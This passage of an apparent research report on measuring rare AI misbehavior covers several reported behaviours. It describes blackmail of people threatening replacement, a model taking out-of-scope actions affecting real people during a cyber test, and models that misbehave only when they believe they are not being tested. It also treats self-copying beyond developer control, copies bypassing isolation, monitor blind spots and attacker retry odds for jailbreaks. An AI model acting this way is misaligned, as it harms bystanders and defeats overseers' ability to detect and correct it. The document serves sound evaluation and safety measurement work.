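They also found the problem when they used real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They measured how likely each of eleven language models was to begin its response with an offensive word, and the straight-line forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low. The second set was only eight times the size of the first, whereas the misuse forecasts covered a hundredfold increase and were more often too high than too low. This is good evidence that forecasts that are accurate on synthetic queries won't be accurate on every natural set.

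They propose training the model so that its rare failures become easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error without making any input riskier. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error on new inputs by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The training set still has to contain the rare kinds of input, so they must be found before the final test, in a larger collection of data.

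Another approach is to specify which prompts a probability refers to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution and estimate how often they cause extremely long or repetitive answers. At each stage, they keep the prompts with the worst answers and search near those for prompts with worse ones. They then multiply the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the probability. If they keep a tenth of the prompts at each of four stages, the estimated probability is one in 10,000. The estimates differed substantially between prompt distributions, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use, but they are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions.

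Testing on realistic conversations avoids that limitation, but the 3/m bound applies again. Eshra and colleagues write that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment estimates how common a behavior will be in realistic conversations but becomes imprecise when the behavior is rare enough.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep forecasting after release, using queries from real use. The highest elicitation probability among recent queries would show how close the model is to a failure, and developers could extend the straight line to estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. They could then check each forecast against the next batch of queries. A sudden change in how people use the model could still cause a failure before developers update the forecast.

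## Which measure fits which threat?

In computer security, a *threat model* describes what an attacker wants and what the attacker is able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea to jailbreak tests. Their *probabilistic threat model* has three parts:

- The *success criterion* defines which answers count as harmful for a given request.
- The *goal distribution* describes which harmful requests attackers make, and how often they make each one.
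- The *conditions* cover everything else that affects an attempt, such as the attacker's resources, constraints and knowledge of the model.

A test approximates the success criterion with a judge and the goal distribution with a list of test requests. Testers also have to decide how to combine several tries at one goal into a single result, for example by counting the goal as met if any of 100 tries succeeds. Together, these choices define the probability that a published attack success rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies leave that probability undefined and report a percentage for a vague idea such as "safety".

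The same three parts also describe threats without an attacker. The goal distribution becomes the mix of situations users bring to the model, and the conditions include how often the model runs, which tools it has and who is watching. Writing down all three parts usually leaves little choice about which measure to use.

### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models, G and H, each have a per-sample rate of 0.1% on the same 100 scenarios. G misbehaves in 10% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 99. H misbehaves in 0.1% of runs of every scenario. If ordinary use is spread evenly over the scenarios, a million uses will produce about 1,000 incidents with either model.

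Suppose an attacker has 100 tries at one randomly chosen scenario. The chance of success is 1.0% against G, because no number of tries would work in 99% of scenarios, and 9.5% against H. If the attacker can choose the scenario, the chance rises to over 99.9% against G but stays at 9.5% against H.

That last figure assumes the attacker knows where G is weak. An attacker who doesn't know can try all 100 scenarios once each, with a 10% chance of at least one success against G and 9.5% against H. With ten tries at each scenario, the chances are 65% and 63%. So G's concentrated weakness protects it only from attackers who need one particular thing, such as help with a specific crime. An attacker who wants any way into a company's systems can move on to other requests until something works.

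The table adds the other threats.

| Threat | Measure | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in ordinary use | Expected incidents in a million uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacker with a fixed goal | Any-of-100 rate, averaged over scenarios | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Attacker who picks the scenario | Any-of-100 rate in the worst scenario | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| One irreversible event | Chance of at least one incident in 1,000 uses | 63% | 63% |
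| Many copies in the same situation | Expected incidents among 10,000 copies in the worst scenario | 1,000 | 10 |
| A stable disposition | All-of-5 rate in the worst scenario | 0.001% | practically zero |
| Faults to repair | Scenarios with a rate above zero | 1 | 100 |

### Ordinary use and irreversible events

The per-sample rate weighted by real use predicts the number of incidents. To predict harm, you also need the average harm of an incident in each scenario, h_i:

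```
expected harm = N × (w_1 × p_1 × h_1 + w_2 × p_2 × h_2 + ...)
```

If an incident costs $10,000 in G's bad scenario and $10 in any other, incidents over a million uses of G will cost about $10 million. Over the same number of uses, H will have about ten incidents in the expensive scenario and 990 in the others, costing about $110,000 in total. The two models have the same per-sample rate, but G does about 90 times as much damage.

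Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses expected harm. It multiplies the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. His objection is fair for catastrophic harm, which has no track record, but applies much less to everyday incidents, which a company can count and price.

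Expected harm is also a poor guide when even one event is unacceptable, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one event in n uses. If each use is a random draw, that chance depends only on the average rate, so G and H are equally dangerous. Even if the uses are related, the chance can't exceed n times the average rate.

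To keep the chance of even one dangerous action below 1% over a million independent uses, the average rate has to be below about one in 100 million. Showing that directly would take about 300 million clean runs, so developers need other evidence, such as the extreme-value forecasts from the previous section, or a separate safeguard. If the safeguard blocks 99.9% of the dangerous actions, the model's own rate only has to be below one in 100,000, which 300,000 clean runs could show. This works only if the safeguard is as effective on the rare cases as on the ones its developers tested.

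### Many copies in one situation

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a faulty update or a widely shared document can put them all in the same situation at once. Suppose 10,000 copies face the same randomly chosen scenario. With H, about ten misbehave, whatever the scenario. With G, there is a 99% chance that none does and a 1% chance that about 1,000 do. Both models average ten incidents, but a team that can clean up ten incidents a day could be overwhelmed by G. The share of scenarios affected gives the chance of such a surge, and the rate within those scenarios gives its size.

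Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a within-scenario rate from a real incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, which was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

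That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. If 10,000 copies had met the same situation under the same conditions, we would expect roughly 1,100 to 3,500 of them to do something similar. This result can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use because it gives almost no information about how often such situations come up.

These calculations assume that each copy acts on its own. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* questions that assumption. Copies may increasingly share memory and context, and they are getting better at bypassing the security measures that separate them, so one misaligned copy could influence others. Suppose each misbehaving copy leads r others to misbehave on average. If r is below one, a single initial case grows to an average of 1/(1-r) cases, which is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is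 0.9. If r is above one, the spread can continue until it runs out of copies. A test that runs every sample in isolation can't measure r, however many samples it takes.

### Stable dispositions and faults to repair

"This model blackmails people who threaten to replace it" is a claim about a disposition. It suggests that the model would do the same next time, so a single case in 100 tries is weak support for it, and the all-of-k rate fits better. In Anthropic's office test, the estimated chance of blackmail in all of five tries is 81% for Claude Opus 4 and 32% for GPT-4.1, based on 100 runs of the blackmail scenario per model. Both figures apply only to that scenario, so a claim that the disposition is general also needs a threshold share, such as the fraction of varied scenarios in which the model misbehaves more than half the time.

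A low all-of-k rate doesn't rule out a bad disposition, though. A model could have a consistent harmful goal but look sporadic because it acts on that goal only when it predicts it won't be caught. Under Anthropic's definition, as thezvi quotes it, misalignment is a property of the computation inside the model and need not be observable from outside. All the measures in this report count behavior, so they provide only indirect evidence about a model's goals.

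For engineers, a list of the affected scenarios is more useful than any percentage. Repairing one scenario would stop all of G's incidents but only 1% of H's. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticisms, since much red teaming aims only to show that a behavior can happen. Similarly, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of real cases of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Such reports are valuable even without a rate, but the number published is a poor way to compare companies, since the company that looks hardest will probably find the most.

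Repeated samples still matter for finding faults and checking repairs. A single run of each scenario would catch G's fault only 10% of the time, while 29 runs of each would catch it 95% of the time. After a repair, 29 clean runs of the bad scenario would show only that its failure rate is probably below the original 10%, which might be only slightly better than before. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

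*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes this use of a test from ranking models. Developers who have just changed a model mainly need to know whether its score has moved, so the absolute level matters less. They can use an unrealistic set of scenarios for years, as long as they don't change it.

### When one run holds many chances

A chatbot's answer to one question is a single chance to misbehave. An agent that works for hours makes hundreds of decisions, each of which could go wrong. If q_t is the chance that the agent first misbehaves at step t, given that it has behaved well until then, the rate for a run of T steps is:

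```
chance that a run misbehaves = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)...(1-q_T)
```

If a model has a constant 0.01% chance of misbehaving at each step, 0.1% of its ten-step runs and 9.5% of its thousand-step runs will contain misbehavior. A newer model that can handle longer tasks may therefore have a higher per-sample rate than its predecessor even if it is equally well behaved at every step. To compare the two fairly, testers have to use tasks of similar length or also report a rate per step or per hour.

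The choice of unit also affects how monitoring results sound. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found a rate of under 0.01% per completion, not per task. If a completion is one response and an agent's task takes 200 of them, up to 2% of tasks could contain an attempt at a rate of 0.01% per completion. The share would be lower if the attempts were concentrated in a few tasks.

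Bunching is likely because the steps of a run are not independent. An agent that hits a blocked permission may hit the same block 50 times before it finishes or gives up. The block is then the scenario, and each encounter is a try, so the any-of-k rate applies within a single run even without an attacker. Frustration or repeated failures could also change the rate from one encounter to the next, as the pressure messages in PropensityBench did.

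If the judge gives one verdict per run, a run with one bad action also counts the same as a run with 30. This is reasonable when the first bad action does most of the damage, as with leaking a secret. When each action does separate harm, as with sending fraudulent emails, the expected number of bad actions per run is the better measure.

### How many tries does an attacker really get?

Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, which implies that a rate counting any success in 200 attempts overstates the danger from real attackers. Others, such as Broadwater, think testing too little is the greater mistake. El Filali and Bedar write that a "single correct output, more than ever, proves nothing".

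Both sides can be right, because they have different conditions in mind. Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can retry all day with nobody watching, so even 10,000 tries is a realistic number. Someone who uses a company's hosted model risks losing the account with every failed attempt. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to detection with probability d, the chance of succeeding before detection is:

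```
chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1-p) × d)
```

If each failed try has a 1% chance of being detected (d = 1%), an attacker who keeps trying succeeds against H 9.1% of the time, about the same as with 100 tries and no detection. At d = 10%, the attacker succeeds 1.0% of the time. Detection helps much less in G's bad scenario, where the attacker still succeeds 92% of the time at d = 1% and 53% at d = 10%. As a rough rule, a company that knows how quickly it catches attackers could set k near 1/d, allowing extra tries for those who open new accounts.

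When that information is missing, a low any-of-200 rate is still good evidence that weaker attackers of the same kind will fail too. A high rate is harder to interpret, because the successes may all depend on tries that a real attacker would never get. A low single-try rate gives little reassurance about anyone who can retry.

Repeated tries can also work in the developer's favor. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a LessWrong post about the August report, lays out Anthropic's argument that it would catch a model doing harm inside the company. A model that takes harmful actions would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitoring can see them. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic could then step in. This argument applies the any-of-k measure to detection. If monitors catch 10% of harmful actions, they have an 88% chance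 of catching at least one of 20.

As with attacks, uneven rates weaken the argument. Suppose the monitors catch every harmful action in one of ten internal systems and none in the other nine. If a model makes all 20 attempts in one randomly chosen system, the chance of catching it is 10%. Such blind spots occur in practice. Anthropic overlooked a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access when it first searched for the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, and it found the fourth incident only when it came across those transcripts weeks later. thezvi adds that Anthropic had not noticed any of the incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The argument also works only for reversible harm, since catching the 20th attempt doesn't undo permanent damage from the first. Anthropic makes a separate case for irreversible threats.

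### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

The August report calls misalignment *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers would expect to see it during training or evaluation. Misalignment is *context-dependent* if it appears only under conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly have missed it.

In this report's terms, pervasive misalignment has a high scenario share. Context-dependent misalignment has a low one, though the within-scenario rate may be very high in the few scenarios affected. The definitions also depend on how people test, because a test that repeats a few scenarios can easily miss a concentrated problem like G's, which a broad test is likely to catch.

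Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". For unknown severe context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it is less confident of this. The difference makes sense because clean runs can show that a common problem is unlikely but can't rule out a trigger that occurs once in a billion uses. An argument that such a trigger poses little risk has to rest on how rarely it would occur and how much damage would follow. The report also lists as a limitation that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

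thezvi objects that the context might be the model's confidence that it is not in a test, or its having enough leverage to gain a lot. Context-dependent misalignment could then be just as dangerous as the pervasive kind, or more so. The first case is awkward for every measure in this report. If a model misbehaves only when it believes the situation is real, its scenario share could be zero in tests and close to 100% in deployment. More test scenarios wouldn't help unless the model took some of them for real.

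Whether a problem is context-dependent or pervasive therefore depends on which population of scenarios you consider. It can be context-dependent in tests and pervasive in real use. Testers can look for this by comparing the misbehavior rate in runs where the model seems to believe the situation is real with the rate in runs where it seems to suspect a test, as Anthropic did with the blackmail scenario. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for how similarly a model behaves in the two cases, and complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of it.

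### A minimum report

No single number serves every threat, but a short set of facts would let readers calculate most of the measures for themselves:

- for each scenario, the number of samples and the number of bad ones, with crashes and unclear verdicts counted separately
- the k behind every any-of-k or all-of-k rate, and whether the tries were exact repeats, new attacks or an attacker adapting to earlier refusals
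- the rule for when to stop sampling a scenario
- how the testers chose the scenarios, including whether they rewrote any to bring out the behavior or selected them after seeing results

For a model like G, the core of such a report could fit on three lines:

```
Scenarios:    100, drawn at random from one month of real use
Samples:      50 per scenario, number fixed in advance
Bad samples:  5 in scenario 17, none in the other 99
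```

From this, a reader can work out a per-sample rate of 0.1%, a scenario share of 1% at 50 samples and a within-scenario rate of 10% in scenario 17. The any-of-10 rate is 69% in that scenario and 0.7% on average across scenarios. The all-of-5 rate in scenario 17 is about one in two million, so the model does not misbehave consistently even in its worst scenario. Readers who expect to encounter scenario 17 more often than the average user does can give it more weight. Only rates for more than 50 tries require further assumptions.

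The stopping rule determines which of these calculations are valid. Stopping at the first success makes the simple fractions invalid. But if every scenario has the same maximum number of tries, and the report gives the try on which each first success came, readers can still calculate the any-of-k rate for any k up to that maximum. The rate is the fraction of scenarios where the first success came within k tries. The equivalent for long agent runs is to report the length of each run and the step at which the agent first misbehaved.

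Readers can't reconstruct these facts later if nobody recorded them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier researchers hadn't logged their data in enough detail to reanalyze. Dinu and Zeba had a similar problem with their benchmark for coding agents. Their surviving results with and without safeguards covered different sets of observations, and the records of where the results came from were incomplete. They concluded that they couldn't say whether the safeguards had caused any difference.

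Outside reviewers need the counts too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers in that position can check the logic of an argument, but they can recalculate a rate only if the document includes the counts behind it. The law doesn't yet ensure that they get those counts. El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires some developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols but gives little guidance on what those protocols should contain.

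Developers reasonably worry that publishing results for each scenario would show attackers where a model is weak, and that publishing the scenarios would let later models train on the test. They can avoid most of both risks by identifying each scenario only by a number and a broad category, such as "computer use" or "customer service", and keeping its text private. Readers can do the calculations with only the counts, and the categories let them roughly match the scenarios to their own use.
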